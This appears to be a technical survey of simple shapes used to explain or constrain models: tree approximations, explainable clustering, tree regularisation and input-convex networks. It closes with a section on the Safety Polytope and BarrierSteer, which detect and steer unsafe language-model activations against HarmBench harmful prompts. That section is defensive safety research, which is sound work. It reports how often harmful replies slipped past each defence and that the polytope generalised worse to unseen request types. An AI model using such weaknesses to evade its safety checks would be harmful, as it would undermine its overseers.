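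If no inputs lie in a gap around the disc, a tree of fixed depth can classify every input correctly. For example, if the gap runs from radius 1 to radius 1.1, a regular octagon drawn around the disc has its corners at radius 1.08, so its whole border lies in the gap and it makes no errors. A tree can use three cuts through the centre to find which eighth of the octagon an input belongs to, then test the side there, for a depth of 4. If the gap is only 0.01 wide, the polygon needs 23 sides and a tree of this kind has a depth of 6.

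The same reasoning applies to an ordinary decision tree that imitates the rule "refuse if x + y < 1". If the inputs are packed closely around the line x + y = 1, a tree with any fixed number of single-feature thresholds has an error near 50%. If instead no applicant's x + y is within 0.1 of 1, a tree whose boundary is a staircase with five steps makes no mistakes.

| Region | Permitted conditions | Outcome |
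|---|---|---|
| Disc | Thresholds on x only | Not approximable |
| Disc | Any half-plane | Approximable, depth unlimited |
| x + y < 1 | Thresholds on x or y | Approximable, depth unlimited |
| Disc with a gap around it | Any half-plane | One constant depth |
| L-shape | Thresholds on x or y | One constant depth (2) |

### Why there are only three outcomes

The proof starts with trees that are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. For a small number γ > 0, a tree is *weak* if it is right on at least a share ½ + γ of the inputs. If the classifier is approximable, then either some fixed depth D is enough to give a weak tree for every distribution, or no single depth is enough for all of them.

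Suppose no single depth works for every distribution, as with the rings around the disc. Then no function f(ε) can limit the depth, because for any f one can build a single distribution that requires a tree deeper than f(ε) for arbitrarily small errors ε. This distribution is a mixture that gives weight ½ to one difficult distribution, ¼ to another, ⅛ to a third, and so on. In the disc example, these would be ever thinner rings. A tree with a very small total error must do reasonably well even on the parts with little weight, so it has to exceed the limit if each part is difficult enough for its weight.

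Now suppose that depth D always provides a weak tree. The proof combines many weak trees into one accurate tree:

1. Take any finite set of inputs and imagine a game in which one player picks an input and the other picks a tree of depth D. However the first player randomises, some tree is right with a probability of at least ½ + γ. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives one random mixture of trees that is right with at least that probability on each input separately.
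2. Draw r trees from this mixture and let them vote. Because the conditions have a finite VC dimension, one fixed r makes the majority right on every input in the set, however large the set is.
3. Turn the vote into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of that, and so on. Each final leaf gives the majority answer along its path. The depth is at most r · D.
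4. Use a large enough sample from the real distribution as the finite set. The finite VC dimension also ensures that a tree of this depth with no errors on the sample has an error of at most ε on the distribution.

Greater accuracy requires a larger sample in step 4, but r and D stay the same, which is why the depth doesn't grow.

The constant depth can be far too large for a person to follow the tree. If each weak tree has three levels and the vote takes 101 trees, the combined tree can have 303 levels. With half-spaces as conditions, a ReLU network always has an exact tree of some constant depth, but that tree may have to represent all of the network's linear pieces. The theorem guarantees only that the depth is finite, and Bressan and colleagues do not address how to find the tree or how much data and computation that would take. They also note that different distributions and tolerances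 may require different trees of the same depth.

A particular bank may not need a deep tree even when the outcome is "depth unlimited", because the definition covers every distribution, including ones that put all applicants next to the border. If applicants are spread evenly over the square, a tree with 50 leaves imitates the diagonal rule with 99% fidelity. For conditions with an infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove that depth proportional to log(1/ε) is enough once weak trees exist, but they leave open whether constant depth is enough.

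### The price of explainability in clustering

Clustering is one of the few problems for which the worst-case loss is known almost exactly. A clustering algorithm divides unlabelled data into k groups, each with a centre. *k-medians* minimises the total distance from the points to their centres, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. *k-means* minimises the sum of the squared straight-line distances. In k-means, each cluster's region contains the points closer to its centre than to any other centre, so it is a convex polytope with up to k − 1 slanted sides.

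An *explainable clustering* replaces these regions with boxes. It uses a tree with a threshold on one feature at each split and exactly k leaves, one for each cluster. The *price of explainability* is the largest possible value, over all datasets, of

$$\frac{\text{cost of the best clustering by a threshold tree with } k \text{ leaves}}{\text{cost of the best unrestricted clustering}} .$$

Dasgupta, Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian posed the question in 2020. For k-medians, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, largely answered it by analysing a very simple algorithm:

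1. Find k centres with an ordinary clustering algorithm.
2. Pick a feature and a threshold uniformly at random.
3. Apply the cut to every box in which it separates at least two centres.
4. Repeat until every box contains exactly one centre, then assign the points in each box to that centre.

The algorithm does not use the data points once it has the centres. Gupta and colleagues prove that its expected cost is at most 1 + H(k−1) times the original cost, where H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1). This factor is 3.83 for ten clusters and 8.48 for a thousand.

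An example with one data point at the origin shows where the sum comes from. The point's own centre is at distance 1, and the other k − 1 centres are at a large distance D, each along a different axis. A random cut separates a centre from the point with probability proportional to the centre's distance. While m distant centres remain, the next cut removes the near centre with probability 1/(mD + 1), leaving the point about D from its new centre. The expected extra distance is therefore close to D/(mD + 1), or about 1/m, and these 1/m terms add up to H(k−1) as m goes from k − 1 down to 1. With ten centres and D = 100, the cuts separate the point from its own centre in only 2.8% of runs, but its expected distance still rises from 1 to 3.75.

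The difficult part is to prove that no other arrangement of centres is worse. Gupta and colleagues also give a shorter proof of almost the same limit. In the arrangement above, suppose each centre has an alarm that rings at a random time, earlier on average for more distant centres. The alarms ring in any given order with the same probability that the cuts remove the centres in that order. Let Qᵢ be the chance that the alarm of distant centre i rings last among those of the distant centres. The expected cost of ending up at centre i is then at most Qᵢ − Qᵢ ln Qᵢ. The chances add up to 1 and their entropy, −ΣQᵢ ln Qᵢ, is at most ln(k − 1), so the total including the near centre is at most 2 + ln(k − 1). For ten clusters that is 4.20.

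No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Gupta and colleagues construct datasets with one centre at the origin and one data point at distance 1 along each axis. Every other centre has the value 1 on a chosen set of s features and 0 elsewhere. To separate such a centre from the origin, the tree must cut one of its s features, and each feature it cuts sends a data point to a centre about s − 1 away. If the sets overlap so little that the tree has to cut many features, every explainable clustering costs at least (1 − o(1)) ln k times the optimum, where o(1) vanishes as k grows. This lower bound matches the upper bound of 1 + H(k−1) except for smaller terms, because H(k−1) also grows like ln k. Unless P = NP, there is also no polynomial-time algorithm that can guarantee a cost within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best tree's for a given dataset.

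The price of explainability is much higher for k-means because squaring the distances gives rare, large errors more weight. In the example with D = 100, the expected squared distance rises from 1 to about 279, and it grows without limit as D increases. Algorithms for k-means therefore can't choose their cuts uniformly. Gupta and colleagues prove that the price is at least a constant times k and at most a constant times k ln ln k. Since ln ln k is below 2 even for a thousand clusters, the price is almost proportional to k. They also cite a result by Charikar and Hu that limits the price to about k^(1−2/d) for d features, apart from powers of log k.

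### Later improvements

The k-medians limit left little room for improvement, but *Dynamic Algorithm for Explainable k-medians Clustering under lp Norm* (Makarychev, Papanikolaou and Shan, 2025) extends it to a family of distance measures. For unsquared straight-line distance, the paper lowers the limit from the order of (log k)^1.5 to (log k)^1.25. Its algorithm can also update the tree as data points are added or removed.

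The random-threshold algorithm achieves its limit of 1 + H(k−1) only on average. Algorithmist, an AI research agent described in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026), proved that a deterministic algorithm can also achieve this limit if either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

For k-means, *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) still lists k ln ln k as the best bound. Loosening the constraints on the tree helps much more than a better algorithm could. Gupta and colleagues cite a result by Makarychev and Shan that if the tree may have 10% more clusters than the original, the bound grows with powers of log k instead of almost in proportion to k. Argov and Wagner point out that a tree with slanted cuts can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though each condition then combines several features.

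### Worst case and measured cost

The loss on real data is usually much smaller than in these constructions. Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020), in *ExKMC*, found that threshold trees with k leaves had a clustering cost only 5% to 30% higher than standard k-means. With two to four times as many leaves, the extra cost fell to 1% or 2% on eleven datasets. The exception was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and they suspect the reason is that single pixels carry too little information about the clusters. They call the worst-case analysis pessimistic. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) responds to this gap by defining the price of explainability for data drawn from a mixture of distributions, rather than for the worst dataset, and relates it to an "explainability-to-noise ratio".

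The price of explainability limits the loss in clustering quality but not the loss in fidelity, so a tree with a low extra cost may still fail to reproduce the original clusters. Suppose every point is at distance 1 from its own centre and 1.05 from another. If all the points switched to the other centre, the k-means cost would rise by only about 10%, but no point would keep its original cluster.

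Argov and Wagner measured agreement directly with the adjusted Rand index, which compares which pairs of points two clusterings put together. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for chance agreement. The table gives their results for the strongest standard method for k-means, with one leaf per cluster.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Tree and k-means | k-means and true classes | Tree and true classes |
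|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ecoli (proteins) | 7 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Beans | 16 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| MNIST | 512 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Caltech 101 | 512 | 101 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Newsgroups | 768 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

On the beans, the tree matches the true classes almost as well as k-means does, even though the two clusterings differ noticeably.

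Agreement is much lower on the four datasets with hundreds of features. The features of these images and texts are outputs of a neural network rather than pixels or words, and these outputs have no established meaning. A tree with a threshold on output 317, for example, loses most of the agreement and is still unreadable.

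## Training a model so that a simple shape fits it

Fitting a surrogate after training leaves the model unchanged. A developer who controls the training can instead train the model so that a simple shape describes it well. This makes the explanation more faithful but may make the model less accurate.

### Charging a network for the size of its tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, add a charge for complexity to the training objective, a method they call tree regularisation. With W for the network's weights, training minimises

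$$\text{prediction loss}(W) + \lambda\,\Omega(W),$$

where Ω(W) is the *average path length* of a decision tree that imitates the network. To measure it, they fit a tree to the network's answers on the training inputs and count how many conditions an average input passes before it reaches a leaf. A person who works through the tree by hand reads only one path, so they prefer this measure to the total number of nodes. It depends partly on how the tree is fitted, for example on the minimum number of examples per leaf, which *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) treats as a setting.

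Gradient descent needs to know how Ω responds to a slight change in each weight, and a fitted tree can't supply that. A slight change usually leaves the tree as it was, and occasionally adds or removes a whole branch. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length:

1. They record the main network's weights during training, fit a tree each time and measure its true path length.
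2. They add examples with random weights, because the early stages of training supply too few.
3. They train the small network on 50 to 100 of these pairs, leaving out old ones, to predict the path length from the weights.
4. They update the main network with the gradient of this prediction.

The tests mainly used networks that read a record step by step, such as a patient's hourly measurements. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. On an artificial task, the penalised network reached an AUC of about 0.9 with a path length of 10, while networks with ordinary penalties on the size of the weights needed a path length of more than 25 to do the same. For patients with sepsis, the penalised network's AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher at path lengths between 2 and 10.

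These comparisons are between networks with equally small trees, so they don't show that a tree can be kept small without losing accuracy. Reaching an AUC of 0.88 in predicting which patients would need a ventilator required a tree with a path length of 60, which is too long to follow by hand. The trees also only approximated the networks, with fidelity between 81% and 93% across 12 prediction tasks. Fidelity was lowest for deaths in hospital, where the tree disagreed with the network on about one case in five.

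One tree for all inputs can be too restrictive, since doctors don't apply the same rules to every kind of patient. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, have experts divide the inputs into groups beforehand, for example by severity of illness, and fit a separate tree to each group. The penalty then has to combine several path lengths. Adding the lengths together reduced the easy groups to a single answer and left the difficult ones complicated. Penalising only the longest path length avoided this, but the trees for different groups alternately grew and shrank, and training took about nine times as long.

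Their solution is a function called sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold from every path length and replaces negative results with zero. The threshold is set so that the remaining numbers, which are the weights, add up to 1. For path lengths of 6.4, 6.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.0, the threshold is 5.7 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and three zeros. Training therefore simplifies only the most complicated groups, but can work on several at once.

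The table shows their results on an artificial task with five groups, 250 noisy training points and a true border made of straight steps.

| Penalty | Accuracy on new points | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| Size of weights | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Tree per group, sum | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Tree per group, longest only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Tree per group, sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

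Here the constraint made the network more accurate, because a tree suits a stepped border and the unpenalised network had learned the noise. On four public datasets and two medical ones, the trees' fidelity was between 88% and 91%. Wu and colleagues don't want 100% fidelity, because they think the network should be free to differ from the tree on difficult cases. They add that a strong penalty brings fidelity close to 100% but reduces accuracy.

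At 99% fidelity, the network is at most one percentage point more accurate than the tree, so a bank might as well use the tree. At 89% fidelity, the network can be up to 11 points more accurate, but the tree misdescribes about one in nine of its decisions.

### Training the model and the surrogate together

In *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025) train a network f and a linear surrogate g at the same time. P is the network's prediction loss, and D is the average of (f − g)² over the data. They call D "fidelity", although a lower value means closer agreement.

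Minimising αP + (1 − α)D with a fixed weight α can raise P, because the sum still falls if D falls by enough. Suppose a network has only two weights, and at some moment the gradient of P is (1, 0) and that of D is (−3, 1). With α = ½, the combined gradient is (−1, ½). A small step of size s against it lowers D by 3.5s and raises P by s, so the network becomes easier to explain but worse at its task.

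The multi-objective method recomputes α at every step. It picks the mixture of the two gradients with the smallest length, which has the solution

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{(\nabla D - \nabla P)\cdot \nabla D}{\lVert \nabla P - \nabla D\rVert^{2}}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1.}$$

In the example, α\* is 13/17 and the combined gradient is (1/17, 4/17). A small step in the opposite direction lowers P and D by the same amount. Each training round first adjusts the surrogate to the current network, then updates the network with such a step. Training ends when no direction lowers both P and D.

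The table compares this method with equal weights and with a network trained on its own and explained afterwards. Errors are mean squared errors. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Measure | Linear model | Trained separately | Equal weights | Multi-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Error | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
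| | D | – | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.0009 |
| Housing | Error | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| | D | – | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| Adult | F1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | D | – | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Magic | F1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| | D | – | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.00003 |

Recomputing α gave closer agreement than equal weights on every dataset, and accuracy was never lower. But compared with separate training, the error on Housing rose by about a sixth and F1 on Magic fell by four points, more than the "less than 3%" reported in the paper's abstract.

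The smallest values of D imply that the network has become almost linear, so it is again unclear why one would keep it. The Housing figures imply that the surrogate's error is at most (√0.27 + √0.014)², or 0.41. That is slightly lower than the error of the linear model fitted directly to the prices, a model that should be hard to beat. The reported spread of D on this dataset is ±0.02, larger than D itself, so the exact value deserves little weight.

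A variant that Charalampakos and colleagues dismiss as inferior may suit a developer who can't give up accuracy. It trains a copy of the separately trained network further, with a penalty for departing from the original's outputs. The retrained copy was as accurate as the original on all four datasets, and D still fell by 64% to 88%, for example from 0.31 to 0.08 on Housing.

### Making one region convex by construction

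Penalties make a simple region likely, whereas a network's design can guarantee it. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, introduced networks whose output is a convex function of the input. A function is convex if its value at any mixture of two inputs is at most the same mixture of its two values, so its graph curves upwards like a bowl. In the ReLU version, the first layer is unrestricted and each later layer computes

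$$z_l = \max(0,\; A_l z_{l-1} + C_l x + b_l), \qquad \text{with no negative entries in } A_l .$$

The output layer has the same form without the maximum. The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Each sum in the first layer is linear in x, and linear functions are convex.
2. A ReLU keeps a convex sum convex. At a mixture of two inputs, the sum is at most the mixture of its two values. The ReLU never decreases, so it preserves this inequality, and it is convex itself, so its output is also at most the mixture of its two outputs.
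3. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function. A negative weight would turn a bowl upside down. The term C_l x is linear, so its weights can have either sign.
4. The same two steps apply to every later layer, up to the output g.

If the model outputs B where g(x) ≤ 0 and A elsewhere, the region of B is convex. When g is zero or below at two inputs, its value at any point between them is at most a weighted average of its values at those inputs, so the model outputs B there too. The region of A is the rest of the input space and can have dents. Both two-neuron networks in "What shape the regions of a trained network have" are of this kind. Class B is the upper-right quarter of the square in one and the diagonal band in the other.

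Convexity also gives a simple shape for A, the class with the dented region. A convex function never lies below its tangent plane, so the model outputs A wherever the tangent plane at an A input is positive. A single gradient therefore gives a half-space that lies inside the region of A. In the network for the L, g is 1 − x − y near the point (0.25, 0.25), which gives the half-plane x + y < 1. This is the largest convex shape that fits inside the L.

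*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses the tangent plane to calculate how far an input can move before the model's answer could change. For the point above, that distance is 0.5/√2, or 0.35. The calculation takes about two milliseconds per image. The method is designed for problems such as spam and malware, where attackers only try to make harmful items look harmless, so only one class needs the guarantee.

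### The measured cost of convexity

In *Input Invex Neural Network*, Sapkota and Bhattarai (2021) compared convex networks with unconstrained ones of similar design. They also tested networks trained to have decision regions that are in one piece and have no holes, but are not necessarily convex. The table gives the accuracy of each type.

| Task | Convex | One piece, no holes | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
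| Two-dimensional toy data | 82.5% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 96.8% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 94.7% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Clothing, convolutional network | 81.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |

Requiring convexity lowered accuracy on the images by 0.3 to 6.5 percentage points, whereas forbidding holes and separate parts barely lowered it. This fits the evidence that the regions of image classifiers have dents but no detectable holes. For the images, Sapkota and Bhattarai trained one network per class and chose the class with the strongest output. Comparing convex functions in this way doesn't keep the final regions convex, so a classifier with convex regions might lose more accuracy.

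Constraining a network doesn't always reduce its accuracy, because a constraint can also prevent the network from memorising its training data. *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks* (2020) reports that convex fully connected networks had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than unconstrained ones. On image datasets where the unconstrained networks overfitted badly, the convex ones were considerably more accurate on new images.

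Part of the measured loss in accuracy may come from the training rather than the shape. Pfrommer and colleagues found that no cat image in a standard set of small photographs is a weighted average of the dog images, or the reverse. The convex hull of the training dog images therefore contains no training cat image, so some input-convex network must classify all the training images correctly. The network they trained classified only 73.4% of them correctly, and they leave closing this gap as an open problem.

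However, perfectly separating the training images would be little evidence that a convex set can also separate new ones. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that a convex set can separate two groups of completely random points, which have no pattern to learn, if there are at least as many dimensions as points.

To better distinguish cats from dogs, they first extend each input x to the pair (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour, and then apply a convex network to this pair. They call such a model feature-convex. It keeps the fast guarantee for one class, but the other class's region is guaranteed to be convex only in the extended coordinates, not in the original pixels. Telling the digits 3 and 8 apart and recognising one family of malware did not require this extension.

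### Convex networks with negative weights

Non-negative weights are sufficient for convexity but not always necessary. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, work out exactly when a ReLU network computes a convex function. With one hidden layer, requiring non-negative weights excludes no convex function that the network could otherwise compute. Where a single neuron switches on, the slope changes in proportion to that neuron's output weight, so a negative weight would bend the graph downwards. The only exceptions are redundant neurons, as in max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which has a negative weight but equals x. One can rewrite such networks without the negative weight.

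With two hidden layers, some convex networks break the rule. Gagneux and colleagues give the example

$$f = \max(0,\,-h_1+h_2-1) + \max(0,\,2h_1+h_2-\tfrac12), \quad h_1=\max(0,x_1),\; h_2=\max(0,x_2).$$

When h₁ switches on, it changes the slope by −1 through the first term if that term is active, and by +2 through the second if that one is active. At that point the first term is active only if h₂ exceeds 1, and in that case the second is active too. The total change is therefore 0 if neither term is active, +2 if only the second is, and +1 if both are, so the graph never bends downwards. No network with non-negative weights and the same two layers of two neurons computes this function.

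The general condition has the same form. It applies to every neuron, at every input where that neuron alone switches. The weights along each active path from the neuron to the output are multiplied, and the products are added up. If every neuron can switch alone and every change of slope comes from a single neuron, the network is convex exactly when this sum is never negative. Among 10,000 random networks with two inputs and two layers of two neurons, about four times as many were convex as satisfied the weight limits. Checking the condition requires finding all the borders between linear pieces, so the weight limits remain the practical choice for training.

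A convex region can also come from an output that isn't convex. For example, passing g through an S-shaped function that always rises makes the output non-convex but leaves both regions unchanged.

### Who bears the cost

Suppose the correct answer to a loan application is A everywhere in the L and B in the missing quarter. One bank uses a model that matches this rule and explains it with the half-plane x + y ≤ 4/3. The model decides every application correctly, but the explanation implies the wrong answer for 8.3% of applicants. A second bank uses the half-plane itself as its model, so its explanation always matches the model's decisions, but 8.3% of those decisions are wrong.

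The second bank could have avoided the loss by using an input-convex network to make the region for B convex instead of the region for A. This works only if one of the two classes has a roughly convex region, and the developer has to pick that class before training.

Wrong decisions and misleading explanations also differ in how easily a bank can detect them. Wrong decisions lower the model's accuracy, which developers routinely measure on labelled cases. A misleading explanation leaves that accuracy unchanged, so the first bank finds its 8.3% only if it compares the explanation with the model. Tree regularisation can cause both problems at once, since the penalty may make some decisions worse while the tree still misdescribes others.

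## A polytope for safe text inside a language model

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, every layer turns the text so far into a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. Nobody can write a rule for which lists belong to safe text, so people label texts as safe or unsafe, and a program can look for a simple shape that separates the two groups of activations.

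*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) fits a convex polytope, called the Safety Polytope, around the activations of safe text. The method uses the polytope to detect unsafe text and to correct activations during generation, without changing the model's weights. The proof that regions are convex in a network's last layer ("What shape the regions of a trained network have") doesn't apply, because the method corrects activations in an earlier layer and because safety is a property of a whole text, not of the next token.

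### From labelled text to facets

The training data come from two sources. BeaverTails is a collection of about 330,000 question-and-answer texts in 14 harm categories, each labeled safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues feed each text to the model and record the activations at its last word. HarmBench supplies prompts meant to elicit harmful text. For these prompts, the researchers record the activations at every token of the model's reply and give each one the label of the whole reply, so even innocuous words at the start of a harmful reply count as unsafe.

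A *concept encoder*, which is one linear layer followed by ReLU units, turns the activations into 16,384 features. A penalty keeps most features at or near zero, so that each is more likely to stand for a single concept. If f is the list of features, the safe region is the set where

$$\phi_k\cdot f \le \xi_k \quad\text{for every facet } k=1,\dots,K .$$

Training adjusts the encoder, the weights φ and the thresholds ξ together. The region is convex in the features, but negative weights on the ReLU outputs can make it non-convex in the activations.

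Computing the convex hull of the safe examples would take far too long in so many dimensions. Chen and colleagues instead adapt the *convex polytope machine*, a method by Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, which treats the task as classification. A safe example has to satisfy every inequality, while an unsafe one has to violate only one. Apart from penalties on the size of the features and weights, the loss is

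$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\;\kappa+\phi_k\cdot f-\xi_k)\;+\;\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\max(0,\;\kappa-\phi_z\cdot f+\xi_z),$$

where κ is a safety margin and z is the facet responsible for that unsafe example. Suppose there are two features, the facets are f₁ ≤ 1 and f₂ ≤ 1, and the margin is 0.2. A safe example at (0.5, 0.9) costs 0.1, because it is only 0.1 from the second facet. An unsafe example at (1.5, 0.2) costs nothing, because it violates the first facet by 0.5, and the second facet doesn't matter.

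Kantchelian and colleagues found that if z is the facet that each example violates most, a few facets tend to get nearly all the examples. Their remedy uses entropy, which is zero when one facet has all the examples and log₂ K when all K facets have equal shares. In Chen and colleagues' version, the program picks unsafe examples at random and moves each to another facet that it violates if this raises the entropy. It stops at ½ log₂ K or after a set number of attempts. An even spread over √K facets reaches that target. With 30 facets, that is only five or six, which may be one reason why many facets were still rarely used.

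Kantchelian and colleagues reported error rates close to those of a standard classifier with curved borders, such as 0.38% against 0.35% for recognising the digit 2. But they fitted two polytopes, one around each class, and compared their scores. This can produce regions that aren't convex, so the results don't show how accurate a single polytope would be.

### What convexity costs in accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared the polytope with an ordinary neural network of about the same size, using activations from HarmBench replies. The table gives test accuracy and its spread over five runs. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

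| Model | Polytope | Ordinary network | Same network, five more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% ± 2.7 | 97.3% ± 0.2 | 91.1% ± 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% ± 0.2 | 92.9% ± 0.1 | 90.7% ± 2.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% ± 0.3 | 87.6% ± 0.2 | 86.1% ± 2.9 |

The polytope scored 2.1 to 6.0 points lower than the network of equal size. Convexity may not explain the whole gap, since the two also use different loss functions. Like the equal-sized network, the deeper network is not restricted to a convex region, yet it did no better than the polytope on two of the three models.

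The loss was smaller on BeaverTails as a whole. The polytope scored 82.2%, 82.2% and 80.3% on the three models, compared with 83.9%, 83.9% and 83.1% for the ordinary network. With a single facet, the polytope is just a half-space, and it still scored 81.2%, 80.2% and 79.5%.

Adding facets improved accuracy more when Chen and colleagues trained on each harm category separately. On Ministral-8B, average accuracy rose from 76.8% with one facet to 82.5% with 40. On all three models, the gains levelled off at around 30 facets. The gains also varied widely between categories. For misinformation, a single facet was right 50% to 56% of the time, little better than guessing, while the best polytopes reached 71.5% to 75.5%. For drug abuse and financial crime on Ministral-8B, no polytope was more accurate than a single facet.

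### What the facets track

Chen and colleagues trained 50 facets on BeaverTails without harm-category labels to check whether the facets would still specialise by category. They then measured how much each facet's score revealed about each category. Without the concept encoder, one facet was strongly associated with eight of the 14 categories. With the encoder, a facet's strong associations were more often limited to a single category.

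They also masked words in texts about child abuse and recorded how the facets' responses changed. One facet reacted mainly to words about kidnapping, another to sexual content, and a third to bullying and, more weakly, to violence. Other facets responded to several concepts. Chen and colleagues divided the association scores by the highest score in each category, so every category has a facet with a score of 1, even if no facet is strongly associated with it.

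### Moving activations back inside

When an activation h₀ lies outside the polytope, the correction looks for a nearby h that lies inside, and the model continues from there. With v_k = φ_k · f(h) − ξ_k, which is positive if h violates facet k, the program takes 100 gradient steps to reduce

$$\lVert h_0-h\rVert_1+\lambda_{1}\sum_k\max(0,v_k)+\lambda_{2}\sum_k\min(0,v_k).$$

The first term keeps the change small, the second penalises violations, and the third rewards moving further inside facets that h already satisfies. Nothing guarantees that h ends up inside the polytope. On Qwen2-1.5B, Chen and colleagues set λ₂ to 500 times λ₁, so the correction does much more than move an activation to the nearest safe point.

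The table gives the share of HarmBench and similar prompts that still got a harmful reply, averaged over nine sets of prompts. In the last column, the ordinary network, instead of the polytope, guided the correction.

| Model | No correction | Polytope | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 16.4% |

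The ordinary network was the more accurate classifier on all three models but was worse at guiding corrections. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good geometric model of the activations is essential. However, their most successful region, which uses an encoder, may not be convex in the activations. A polytope without the encoder is convex in the activations, but on Ministral-8B the harmful share with it was 51.5% across seven sets of prompts, compared with 47.9% without any correction and 1.7% with the encoder.

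General ability seemed almost unaffected. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, scores went from 45.8% to 45.7% for Llama2-7B and from 63.4% to 63.3% for Ministral-8B, and stayed at 52.7% for Qwen2-1.5B. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades conversations out of 10, Llama2-7B rose from 6.00 to 6.59 and Ministral-8B from 7.26 to 8.33, while Qwen2-1.5B fell from 6.03 to 5.49. A safety correction is unlikely to improve conversation by a full point, so these changes probably reflect inconsistent grading more than changes in ability.

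Another result suggests that the polytope often misjudges harmless text on Ministral-8B. When the program replaced any flagged token with "Sorry" instead of correcting the activation, the MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the polytope must have flagged many ordinary exam questions. Correcting the activations probably left the answers intact because the edits were small.

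After correction, Ministral-8B also answered many of the HarmBench prompts with incoherent text. Such text is usually harmless, so it may account for some of the drop from 55.8% to 3.3%.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *BarrierSteer* with a stricter test. They trained the polytope on 320 kinds of harmful request and tested it on 80 others, whereas the original test could include kinds seen in training. They also tested their own method, BarrierSteer, which replaces the flat facets with curved ones computed by small neural networks.

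| Model | No correction | Safety Polytope | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% |

The polytope did much worse than first reported. These averages exclude the hardest set of prompts. With the same exclusion, the original results would have been below 0.1% for Llama2-7B, 1.7% for Ministral-8B and 0.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. The polytope seems to have learned what particular requests look like as well as what harmful text has in common.

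MMLU scores again barely changed, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 12.6%. Four of the five activation-editing methods that Tran and colleagues tested, including their own, roughly halved that score, so flat facets aren't the cause of the drop. MMLU scores may not reflect such damage because the test is multiple-choice and doesn't require several lines of working.

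In a separate test, Tran and colleagues trained one boundary for each of 14 harm categories and combined them. Flat boundaries cut the share of harmful replies from 22.8% to 2.9%, and curved ones to 0.9%. Curved boundaries worked better here, but the ordinary network in Chen and colleagues' test also had a curved boundary and worked worse. The loss function and the correction procedure probably matter as much as the shape.

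### Two facets per category

Finding the number of facets normally takes trial and error. In a July 2026 follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues try to avoid this search. They fit a separate polytope to each BeaverTails category and replace the concept encoder with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active features. They then cluster the unsafe examples and start with one facet per cluster.

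On Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, they report that two facets are best for 12 of the 14 harm categories, with accuracies between 94.9% and 99.0%. One category needed three facets, and the table has no result for sexual content, the remaining category.

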